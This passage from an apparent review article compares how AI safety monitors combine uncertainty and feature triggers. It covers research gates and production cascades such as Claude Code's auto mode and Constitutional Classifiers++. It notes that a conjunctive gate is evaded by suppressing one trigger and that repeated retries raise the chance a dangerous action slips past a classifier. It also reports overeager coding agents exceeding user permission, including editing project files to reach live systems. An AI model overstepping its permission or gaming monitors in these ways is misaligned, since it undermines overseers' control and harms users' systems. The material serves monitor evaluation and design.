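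Separate monitors' misses can be closer to independent. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) combined pairs of safety monitors so that either could flag a request, and lowered their sensitivity until each pair flagged at most 1% of harmless requests. Of 344 requests that the monitors should have caught, gpt-oss-safeguard and Latent Guard both missed 190, almost exactly the 192 expected if their misses were independent. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard both missed 163, compared with an expected 149, a difference that could be due to chance.

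Limiting the overall false-alarm rate to 1% increased the number of missed requests. Under the either-may-fire rule, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 163 requests at that limit. When each kept its own 1% threshold, the pair missed only 108 but flagged 1.8% of harmless requests. Averaging the two monitors' rankings, which amounts to an equally weighted sum, reduced this pair's misses from 163 to 133 at the same overall 1% limit. But it increased misses for gpt-oss-safeguard and Latent Guard from 190 to 211. Averaging also worsened results for every pair that included Llama Guard 3, because that monitor's poor rankings made the combined ranking less accurate.

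If either of two triggers is enough to activate a gate, its false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of their separate rates, however correlated the triggers are. *ReAP* (2026), which combines two alarms for robot failures in this way, points out that a guarantee for each alarm doesn't carry over to the pair. Adding triggers can raise false alarms along with detections, so the number of detections alone can overstate the benefit. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), the best single classifier detected 46 of 49 test cases, the best pair detected 48, and a third classifier added nothing. The thresholds stayed the same as classifiers were added, so the larger groups could also have raised more false alarms.

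### Harmless doubt and confident faults

The first example, in which a programmer asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", can show how the gates differ. Here the feature trigger detects commands that delete data.

| | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| **High uncertainty** | The agent can't tell whether the request covers remote branches, and is about to delete them | The agent hesitates between two equally good names for a new file |
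| **Low uncertainty** | The agent wrongly assumes that the request covers remote branches, and is about to delete them without hesitation | The agent runs the project's tests, as the programmer asked |

The gates handle these four cases as follows:

| Case | Uncertainty only | Feature only | Both must fire | Either may fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, deleting branches | Acts | Acts | Acts | Acts |
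| Unsure, naming a file | False alarm | Silent | Silent | False alarm |
| Confident, deleting the wrong branches | Miss | Acts | Miss | Acts |
| Confident, running tests | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The conjunctive gate does not intervene in the harmless choice of a file name, but it also misses the confident deletion. A weighted sum or a moving threshold can still catch that deletion if the feature signal is strong enough.

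Requiring both signals misses some cases where the agent is confident, which may be acceptable where confident deletions are nearly always correct. If the programmer listed the exact branches to delete, for example, the agent is rightly confident, and the feature trigger alone would raise a false alarm. But the gate is dangerous where the agent often misunderstands requests without any sign of doubt. Someone trying to evade it also only has to suppress one of its triggers.

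Confident errors are common in factual answers. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) distinguishes between errors a model makes because it lacks a fact and errors it makes because it has learned a wrong one. Its answers tend to vary in the first case but can stay confident and consistent in the second, where the most direct way to detect an error is to compare the answer with outside evidence.

In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), 39–99% of hallucinations, depending on the dataset, had zero semantic entropy because repeated answers to the same question all had the same meaning. A gate that requires both semantic entropy above zero and a second trigger would miss all of these. When the repeated answers agreed, median token uncertainty was higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of seven datasets. But 21–56% of these consistent hallucinations had lower token uncertainty than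 the typical correct answer, so even a gate that acts on either signal would miss many of them.

### SteerAct: waiting for enough evidence of failure

*SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a conjunctive gate to decide when to steer a robot. The robot runs on an action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. For each task, the researchers record 24 trial runs and label each as a success or failure. They then choose the SAE feature whose pattern of activity differs most between successes and failures.

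A pattern here is the order of three measurements, such as "low, high, middle". The method counts how often each of the six possible orders occurs, so it can compare runs of different lengths without matching them moment by moment. During a new run, it repeats these steps at every decision:

1. Measure the feature's activity and update the summary of its patterns so far.
2. Check the support gate. The software generates 500 variations of the summary that are plausible given the limited data. The check passes if at least 65% of them are close to enough of the recorded runs.
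3. If the support gate is open, check the failure gate. This check passes if the summary is closer to the failed runs than to the successful ones.
4. Open a gate only after a fixed number of consecutive passes, and close it only after a fixed number of consecutive failed checks. If the support gate is closed, reset the failure gate.
5. If both gates are open, try steering strengths from −10 to 10 and apply the one expected to bring the pattern closest to the successful runs. The chosen strength can be zero.

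Consecutive checks keep the gates from switching rapidly on and off. They don't reduce false alarms as much as independent checks would, because each check reuses nearly all the measurements from the one before.

With the action model π0.5, SteerAct raised the average success rate from 69.0% to 77.7% on nine simulated tasks and from 31.1% to 52.2% on three tasks with a physical robot. The researchers tested the gates separately on eight other simulated tasks, with 200 attempts per task.

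| Steering | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 23.6% |
| Without gates | 22.4% |
| Failure gate only | 23.1% |
| Support gate only | 29.9% |
| Both gates | 36.1% |
| Only after 10 decisions | 24.6% |
| Only after 20 decisions | 24.9% |

The failure gate alone added 0.8 points over steering without gates, the support gate alone added 7.5, and both together added 13.8. The failure gate therefore helped only when combined with the support gate, probably because comparisons based on a few measurements are unreliable. A fixed delay did not have the same effect. The 6-point difference between using both gates and using the support gate alone is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the first three rows of the table don't differ reliably.

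Most of the gates' 12-point gain over no steering probably comes from their timing. Zhou and colleagues don't compare the gates with random steering at the same firing rate, but steering without gates slightly lowered the success rate, so steering less often at random would be unlikely to produce such a gain.

However, neither gate is an uncertainty trigger. The support gate tests whether the monitor has enough evidence to judge the run, and it could be closed when the action model is completely confident or open when the model is unsure.

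In SteerAct, the two gates together added more than their separate gains combined. *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (2026) found the opposite in a small network that solves mazes by repeatedly updating its internal state, where either gate alone gave most of the benefit. One gate delayed steering for the first few updates, and the other adjusted its strength according to the entropy of the network's predictions. Accuracy was 78.8% with both gates, 75.0% without the entropy gate and 63.8% without the delay. With neither gate, it fell to 30.0%, a much larger loss than the two separate losses combined. Each gate can partly compensate for the other, so removing them one at a time may understate their value.

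### Entropy that moves a risk threshold

*Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) presents EGDR, a method that directly combines an uncertainty signal with a feature signal. It aims to stop models from describing objects that aren't in an image.

The researchers compare a model's activations when it can see an image with those when the image is hidden. They then remove the part associated with guesses based on language alone to obtain a direction *v* that reflects visual evidence. The risk for a token with activation *h* is the negative cosine similarity between *h* and *v*, so it is high when the activation shows little sign of visual evidence. The basic threshold *τ* is the 80th percentile of the risk when the model answers correctly, which is −0.094 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

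EGDR then works as follows for each new token:

1. Take the entropy of the previous token's probabilities, since the current token's probabilities aren't available yet.
2. Rescale it to a number *e* between 0 and 1. The scale comes from the range of entropies at which the model commits to short answers.
3. Compute the threshold for this token as *τ* − 0.5 × *e* × |*τ*|.
4. If the risk exceeds this threshold, steer the activation along *v*.

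The threshold is −0.094 when the model is confident and −0.141 when it is very unsure. A token with a risk of −0.12 is therefore steered only if *e* is above about 0.55. The formula uses the absolute value of *τ* because *τ* is negative here. Multiplying *τ* by (1 − 0.5*e*) would raise the threshold and make the gate less sensitive when the model is unsure.

Unlike a conjunctive gate, EGDR always steers when the risk exceeds −0.094, even if the model is confident. Uncertainty can only make it more sensitive. It therefore steers in confident cases with a strong feature signal, which a conjunctive gate would miss, but it also intervenes more often. On long captions, *e* is at its maximum for 71.6% of the tokens, so in practice the gate mostly switches between two thresholds.

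Alvi and colleagues compared EGDR with a fixed threshold, and with a lower fixed threshold that fires about as often as EGDR does.

| Gate | Tokens steered | Captions with a nonexistent object | Object mentions that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 53.0% | 15.3% |
| Fixed threshold | 21.0% | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Lower fixed threshold | 58.2% | 30.5% | 14.0% |
| EGDR | 58.0% | 29.0% | 13.6% |

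The feature trigger with a fixed threshold accounts for most of the reduction in faulty captions. EGDR lowers the share of faulty captions by another 3 percentage points, but half of that comes from steering at more tokens. The remaining 1.5 points come from using entropy to choose those additional tokens. Alvi and colleagues call this margin modest and give no confidence intervals, so it may not be stable.

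EGDR's advantage over the original fixed threshold grew from 0.5 points for captions of up to 64 tokens to 3 points for captions of up to 512. This fits the idea that entropy is more useful in longer text, but the comparison doesn't control for the firing rate. Steering also shortened the captions, from 96 to 88 words on average, which leaves fewer chances to mention a nonexistent object. The fixed threshold shortened them by nearly as much, so length explains little of the difference between the gates.

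The experiment shows that adding entropy to a feature trigger may help a little. It doesn't include a gate that uses entropy alone, so it can't show how much adding the feature trigger to entropy helps.

### Few direct comparisons

Few experiments compare uncertainty triggers, feature triggers and a combination of the two on the same task. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of trigger but don't test them together. They steered two models towards less toxic, more fearful or sadder text, with each gate steering the same share of tokens. The feature gate chose tokens whose activations matched the desired behaviour least. The uncertainty gates chose tokens that followed high entropy or a rise in entropy, and a control chose tokens at random.

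The feature gates changed the text most in all six combinations of model and target. When only a small share of tokens could be steered, the feature gates had two to three times the effect of the uncertainty gates or the random control. They also damaged the text less. In one test with Gemma 2 2B, steering half the tokens raised perplexity from 23.0 to 24.5 with the feature gate, 28.1 with the high-entropy gate and 30.2 with the random control.

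These tasks favour feature triggers because the gate measures the same property that the steering is meant to change. Uncertainty about the next word has no obvious connection to how sad a text is, but it may be more informative about factual errors.

Eshraghi and colleagues also tested a weighted sum of two readings of the feature signal, one for the current token and one averaged over roughly the last five. With half the tokens steered, using the sum to choose them lowered the toxicity score by 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the current reading alone, 0.15 for the average alone and 0.12 for random choice. The gain over the current reading alone is small relative to the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.02 for each method.

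Sadeghi and Becker compared a probe gate with an entropy gate for steering models towards "I don't know". On Llama, the probe gate with a looser threshold kept 91% of the wanted abstentions but also 63% of the losses of right answers. Requiring a second signal would improve on this if it prevented many of these losses while blocking few of the wanted abstentions.

Such a test would take little extra computation. Sadeghi and Becker steered either the whole answer or none of it, so they could work out a gate's results from saved answers, using the steered version where the gate fired and the original elsewhere. These answers matched those from running the gate in at least 99.7% of cases. Researchers could use the same saved answers to compare an uncertainty gate, a feature gate, both combination rules and a random gate with the same firing rate. This shortcut doesn't work for SteerAct or EGDR,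 because each intervention changes what the monitor measures next.

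## Two-stage triggers in production systems

Companies run cascades on live traffic, mainly because a careful check of every output would take too much computation or raise too many false alarms. Two of Anthropic's systems are unusually well documented. Auto mode reviews actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Constitutional Classifiers++ screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

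### How auto mode reviews an action

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or edits files. In auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company switched individual and team subscriptions to auto mode in August. By November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

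Many actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic divides them into three groups:

1. **Harmless or pre-approved actions** go ahead at once. These include reading and searching files, and anything the user has allowed with a rule. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
2. **Edits to files inside the project folder** also go ahead, since the programmer can inspect and undo them with version control software.
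3. **Everything else** goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Otherwise, the agent could argue for a bad command, and hostile text on a web page could influence the verdict. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool output, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, where an agent trying to help exceeds what the user allowed. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages too, leaving only the commands, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

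Because of this restriction, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

The first stage answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model receives the same input with a different final instruction, reasons step by step and gives the final verdict. The system can reuse most of the first stage's computation because the two inputs are almost identical.

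A human takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, and users can't change these limits. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode resumes once the user approves an action by hand. If the classifier returns no verdict, the action doesn't run.

Because an unattended run has no human to call, Claude Code originally ended the run when it reached the block limit. According to the November documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, however many actions it has blocked. This gives an agent more chances to get a dangerous action past the classifier. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 43% after three attempts and 84% after ten. The true figures should be lower because real attempts resemble each other, so a classifier that blocks one will probably block the next.

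### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had denied or someone had flagged afterwards, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
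| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the data leaks that the first stage caught.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The direction of the change is certain because the second stage can release actions but cannot add blocks. The test set also contains only actions that someone noticed, and the classifier may do worse on the kinds that people overlook.

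To see what these rates mean in use, suppose that one in every 1,000 actions is dangerous and that the overeager cases are typical of them. Out of 100,000 actions, the cascade would produce the following results:

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 7 | 17 |
| False alarms | 8,492 | 400 |
| Precision | 1.1% | 17% |

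Even with both stages, about five in six blocks would be mistaken. Precision, the share of blocks that are correct, stays between 15% and 19% across the whole confidence interval for the miss rate. It depends much more on the base rate. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, precision would be about 2%.

Under the same assumption, the second stage loses about 10 catches and avoids about 8,100 false alarms, or roughly 780 false alarms per lost catch. That tradeoff is good when a mistaken block leads to one retry and a dangerous action takes an hour to repair, but it may be bad when the action could erase a company's production database. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

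The second stage also keeps the retry limits workable. If false alarms occurred independently, the first stage alone would reach twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and the user would have to step in. With both stages, reaching twenty blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions.

### Recognising danger but misjudging consent

Auto mode's classifier decides whether an action is dangerous and whether the user has authorised it. It should block only actions that are both dangerous and unauthorised, so it can let a dangerous action through just by wrongly concluding that the user authorised it.

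In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a deletion or a forced overwrite of shared code as dangerous, but then accepted something the user had said as permission for it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't mentioned overwriting the shared history. In other cases, the classifier treated a user's earlier approval of one similar action as general approval. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

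According to Anthropic's later documentation, a user can lift a block only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. An approval normally covers one action. Some actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders, stay blocked whatever the user says in the conversation.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, outside researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well the classifier handles unclear permission. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each environment contained similar items that the agent was not allowed to touch. The agent attempted 142 actions that exceeded its permission, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81%).

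The classifier never received 51 of those 115, because they were edits to files inside the project. When the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file was missing, the agent often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects. Anthropic skips such edits because programmers can undo them, but that reason is weaker when a project file controls a live system. The classifier also did poorly on the actions it checked, missing 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70%) and blocking 22 of 69 authorised ones (32%). Auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

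Ji and colleagues deliberately made the requests ambiguous, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. A monitor's error rates depend strongly on the cases it receives.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar monitor called Auto-review, but it uses a fixed rule instead of a first classifier. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and the monitor checks only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The monitor approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The monitor caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions.

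In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the monitors of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the 128 requests that Ji and colleagues had used. Claude Code's monitor approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Of 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the agent's tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so.

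The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, and had the monitors judge the same recorded actions again.

| Monitor | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Authorised actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which adjusting a threshold can't achieve. The "before" rate for Claude Code is 67% here and 54% in the original run because its classifier doesn't always classify the same action the same way. In three passes over the same 24 out-of-scope actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16.

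The experiment separates two problems with consent. In the misses Anthropic examined, the user had given some permission and the classifier stretched it too far. In most of Yang and colleagues' cases, the monitor had no way of knowing the limits, however well it reasoned. Stating the limits also helped the agents directly. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the added sentences, none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. However, the researchers took those sentences from the answer key, and real users may state their limits incompletely or wrongly.

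Using a stronger classifier did not reliably help. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 5, it refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. This was the only reason misses fell from 10 to 1 of the 24 actions, and it also raised mistaken blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions from 23 to 134.

Codex's errors show another weakness of requiring two conditions, which is that a monitor can identify an action as unauthorised and still approve it. Codex's monitor rates authorisation and risk separately. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 76 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible.

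### Comparing auto mode with human approval

Auto mode's error rates should be compared with those of the human approval it replaces. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and argues that many approve by reflex, which is often called approval fatigue. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly everything if dangerous actions were rare. Better evidence is that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some shell commands in advance.

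Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment, for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, whereas auto mode blocked 89%.

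The published totals make it possible to reconstruct how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A gate that stopped a command whenever either the tester or auto mode objected would have caught 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were a particularly weak check on the commands that auto mode missed.

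Their rejection rate for the dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

The testers worked in a prepared environment with none of their own code or data at risk, and may have been less careful than a programmer whose own files were in danger. The planted commands may also have been easier for auto mode to catch than real overeager actions, which grow out of the task and can look like reasonable steps. The reported results don't include how often the testers and auto mode rejected harmless commands, so they compare only misses. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

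In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepts the main conclusion and agrees that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

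Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or experience. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

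### A probe followed by a classifier

In January 2026, Anthropic researchers presented a cascade that starts with a probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how it guards the chat model Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. A linear probe reads the model's activations at every token of every exchange.
2. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange. The classifier is a version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 that the researchers trained for this purpose, and it reads the user's request together with the answer.
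3. The system combines the two scores and stops the answer if the result is too high.

The final score is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are logits, which are positive when harm is more likely than not. Suppose the final threshold is zero and the classifier gives an exchange a score of −3. If the probe gives it 2, the final score is −0.25 and the answer continues. If the probe gives it 4, the final score is 0.85 and the system stops the answer, although the classifier's score alone would have let it continue. In auto mode, by contrast, the second stage alone makes the final decision.

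Combining the probe with the classifier works well partly because they make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, their rankings of exchanges were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Pairing the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers, and it used less computation.

To prevent one odd token from triggering the probe, the researchers train it on an average of the latest 16 scores:

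smoothed score = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*₁₆) / 16

If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 16, the average over the 16-token window is −0.875, so the exchange still looks harmless. If all 16 tokens score 1, the average is 1, which indicates harm even though no single token stands out. In tests, windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens let more attacks through.

In live use, the system instead updates a running average with each token:

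new average = *a* × latest score + (1 − *a*) × previous average

The constant *a*, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the average responds. In this version, the system stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins with harmless text. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to treat ordinary openings as suspicious because some of them lead to harm. The researchers therefore give the most weight to tokens where the probe's smoothed score is highest. Training then barely penalizes the probe for rating a harmless opening as harmless, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. Smoothing and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best.

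On recorded attacks, the probe alone did nearly as well as the Haiku classifier. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so it may respond partly to the topic. These false alarms matter less in a first stage, because they lead only to a second check.

### What a flag rate measures

Cunningham and colleagues tested the cascade in a shadow deployment, in which a monitor processes real traffic and its developers record the verdicts without acting on them. The developers can measure how often the monitor would fire and how much computation it needs without risk to users, but they can't observe how users would respond to a block.

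From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The classifier therefore cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it. Anthropic's original classifiers, which examined requests and answers separately, had refused 0.38% of production traffic.

Much of this improvement came before the new cascade. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design and tested two intermediate systems.

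| System | Share of traffic flagged | Computation (rebuilt older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The rebuilt version of the older design already flagged 0.073%, so most of the drop from 0.38% did not depend on the probe. The final system flagged slightly more than either intermediate system, though differences in traffic may explain part of this.

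The gain in computation is clearer. The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the single classifier and 8 times less than the cascade of two classifiers. Running a classifier on only 5.5% of traffic would by itself reduce computation about 18-fold, and a more efficient classifier probably accounts for most of the remaining reduction. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

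The same article describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system refuses. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so someone would have to label the flagged exchanges to measure the false-alarm rate.

The flag rate still limits the false-alarm rate. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%, even if every flag was a mistake. But the flag rate is a poor guide to precision, the share of flags that are correct. In a million exchanges, the system would flag 500. If 100 of the million were harmful and the system caught 90 of them, 18% of the flags would be correct. If only 10 were harmful and it caught 9, fewer than 2% would be.

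A low flag rate can also mean that a monitor misses more, so misses need to be tested separately. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system and found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the rebuilt older design. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because at the older design's rate the testers would have found about 3.7 weaknesses in the final system on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

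### Uncertainty in deployed systems

Neither of Anthropic's cascades combines an uncertainty trigger with a feature trigger. Both stages of auto mode check for dangerous actions that the user hasn't authorised, and both parts of Constitutional Classifiers++ check for harmful content. OpenAI's Auto-review also assesses risk and authorisation. As their developers describe them, none of the three uses token entropy, disagreement between repeated answers or any other measure of the monitored model's uncertainty.

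Kramár and colleagues come closer with a cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The system allows requests that their probe scores below a lower threshold and flags those it scores above a higher one. Scores in between are treated as uncertain, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies those requests. When the cascade passed about 8% of requests to Gemini, its weighted error rate was lower than that of either classifier alone, though with wide error bars. A version that used about a fiftieth of Gemini's computation still did better than Gemini alone.

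This uncertainty trigger measures the monitor's uncertainty about its own verdict. A request can be hard for the probe to classify even when the monitored model is confident in its answer, and vice versa. Kramár and colleagues don't say whether the probes deployed in Gemini are part of such a cascade.

Auto mode has a similar, narrow rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier blocks certain forced deletions when the target is a variable whose value doesn't appear in the conversation, since it can't determine what the command would delete. The block clears if the agent repeats the command with the exact path. The intervention is again triggered by the monitor's own lack of information.

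A monitored model that is uncertain can still bring in human oversight by asking a question. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude Code stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. These questions depend on the agent detecting its own uncertainty, and no separate monitor checks whether it should have asked. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request explicitly calls for them.

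## Correct and ambiguous cases that look like faults

Auto mode's classifier made many of its errors on requests with no stated limits. Other monitors have similar trouble because some good outputs resemble faults and some requests contain too little information for anyone to judge them.

| Case | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | A question asks which of two people was forgetful, and the text doesn't say | Say that it can't tell, or ask |
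| Unknown purpose | Someone asks for the security flaws in a program, either to fix them or to exploit them | It depends on who is asking and why |
| Lookalike | The text states that the older of two people was forgetful, and the model names that person | Give this answer, although it matches a stereotype |

A monitor that reads the text can in principle tell insufficient evidence from a lookalike by checking whether the text supports the answer. It can't determine the purpose of the security request this way. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the dilemma that the same tools can help defenders and attackers, and both may type the same words.

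### A signal that rises on right answers

Kim and colleagues' monitor against stereotypes, which changed the correct answer "the son" to "not enough information", had to handle both insufficient evidence and lookalikes. The researchers tested it on the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of paired questions. Each pair has an ambiguous version, in which the text doesn't reveal the answer, and a clear version, which adds the missing evidence. Both versions offer three options: an answer that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and "not enough information".

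The model reasons in steps. After each step, the software checks how likely the model would be to choose each option if it had to answer immediately. The signal is

*b* = max(0, *p*(stereotyped answer) − *p*("not enough information"))

If the model gives the stereotyped answer a probability of 0.85 and "not enough information" 0.06, *b* is 0.79.

To avoid reacting to weak or passing signs, the monitor adds up the readings with CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a statistical method for detecting a change in a series of measurements. The total after step *t* is

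*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ − *k*)

The software subtracts an allowance, *k*, at every step, so readings below *k* shrink the total. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of harmless steps doesn't offset later bad ones. When the total exceeds a threshold *h*, the monitor inserts a message that names the suspected problem and prompts the model to reflect. The monitor then can't fire again on the next step.

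A second version of the monitor replaces the probabilities with a judge, a language model that scores each step from 0 to 10 for how much it relies on stereotypes. Dividing the score by 10 gives *b*. The researchers trace how this version handles a question about age that Mistral-7B answered, where *k* was 0.40 and *h* was 0.60.

| Step | Reading *b* | *b* − *k* | Total *S* | Above 0.60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
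| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | No |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.20 | Yes |

Both steps received the highest possible score, but the first raised the total only to the threshold, not above it. The monitor intervened after the second step, and Mistral gave the correct answer. Without an intervention, Mistral chose the stereotyped answer. A schedule that intervened at every fifth step made no difference, because Mistral finished before the fifth step.

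The version based on probabilities did much worse on clear questions. The table shows accuracy for the six open-weight models with complete results. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of questions that would have to be ambiguous for the monitor to do more good than harm.

| Model | Clear questions, without → with monitor | Ambiguous questions, without → with monitor | Ambiguous share needed |
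|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81.5% → 74.0% | 73.0% → 74.8% | 81% |
| Gemma-9B | 74.7% → 61.1% | 94.6% → 97.3% | 83% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 71.8% → 55.4% | 57.5% → 66.5% | 65% |
| Qwen-7B | 79.5% → 73.0% | 94.8% → 96.6% | 78% |
| Llama-8B | 73.5% → 71.7% | 92.5% → 93.1% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.4% → 90.0% | 89.8% → 92.5% | 13% |

The drop on clear questions could be due to chance for only one of the six models, the DeepSeek model, which is also the only one trained for extended reasoning.

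The 3,112 spoiled and 761 repaired answers mentioned earlier probably come from Qwen-1.5B alone. They give a net loss of 2,351 answers. Qwen-1.5B's drop of 16.4 points, on between 13,000 and 16,000 questions, is a net loss of about 2,100 to 2,600 answers, while the six models' drops together would be more than 6,000.

The damage occurs because good reasoning drives the signal to its maximum when the evidence supports the stereotyped answer. On the clear question about the son, Qwen-7B only repeated what the text stated, and *b* was 1.00. On an ambiguous question, the model inferred without evidence that a judge was likely to have had a formal education, and *b* was lower, at 0.79. The monitor intervened on the ambiguous question, and the model correctly changed its answer from "the judge" to "can't answer".

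The monitor doesn't seem to disrupt every answer that involves a personal characteristic. On questions where age or pregnancy legitimately mattered and no option matched a stereotype, it corrected 19 wrong answers and made 17 correct ones wrong, but the test was small.

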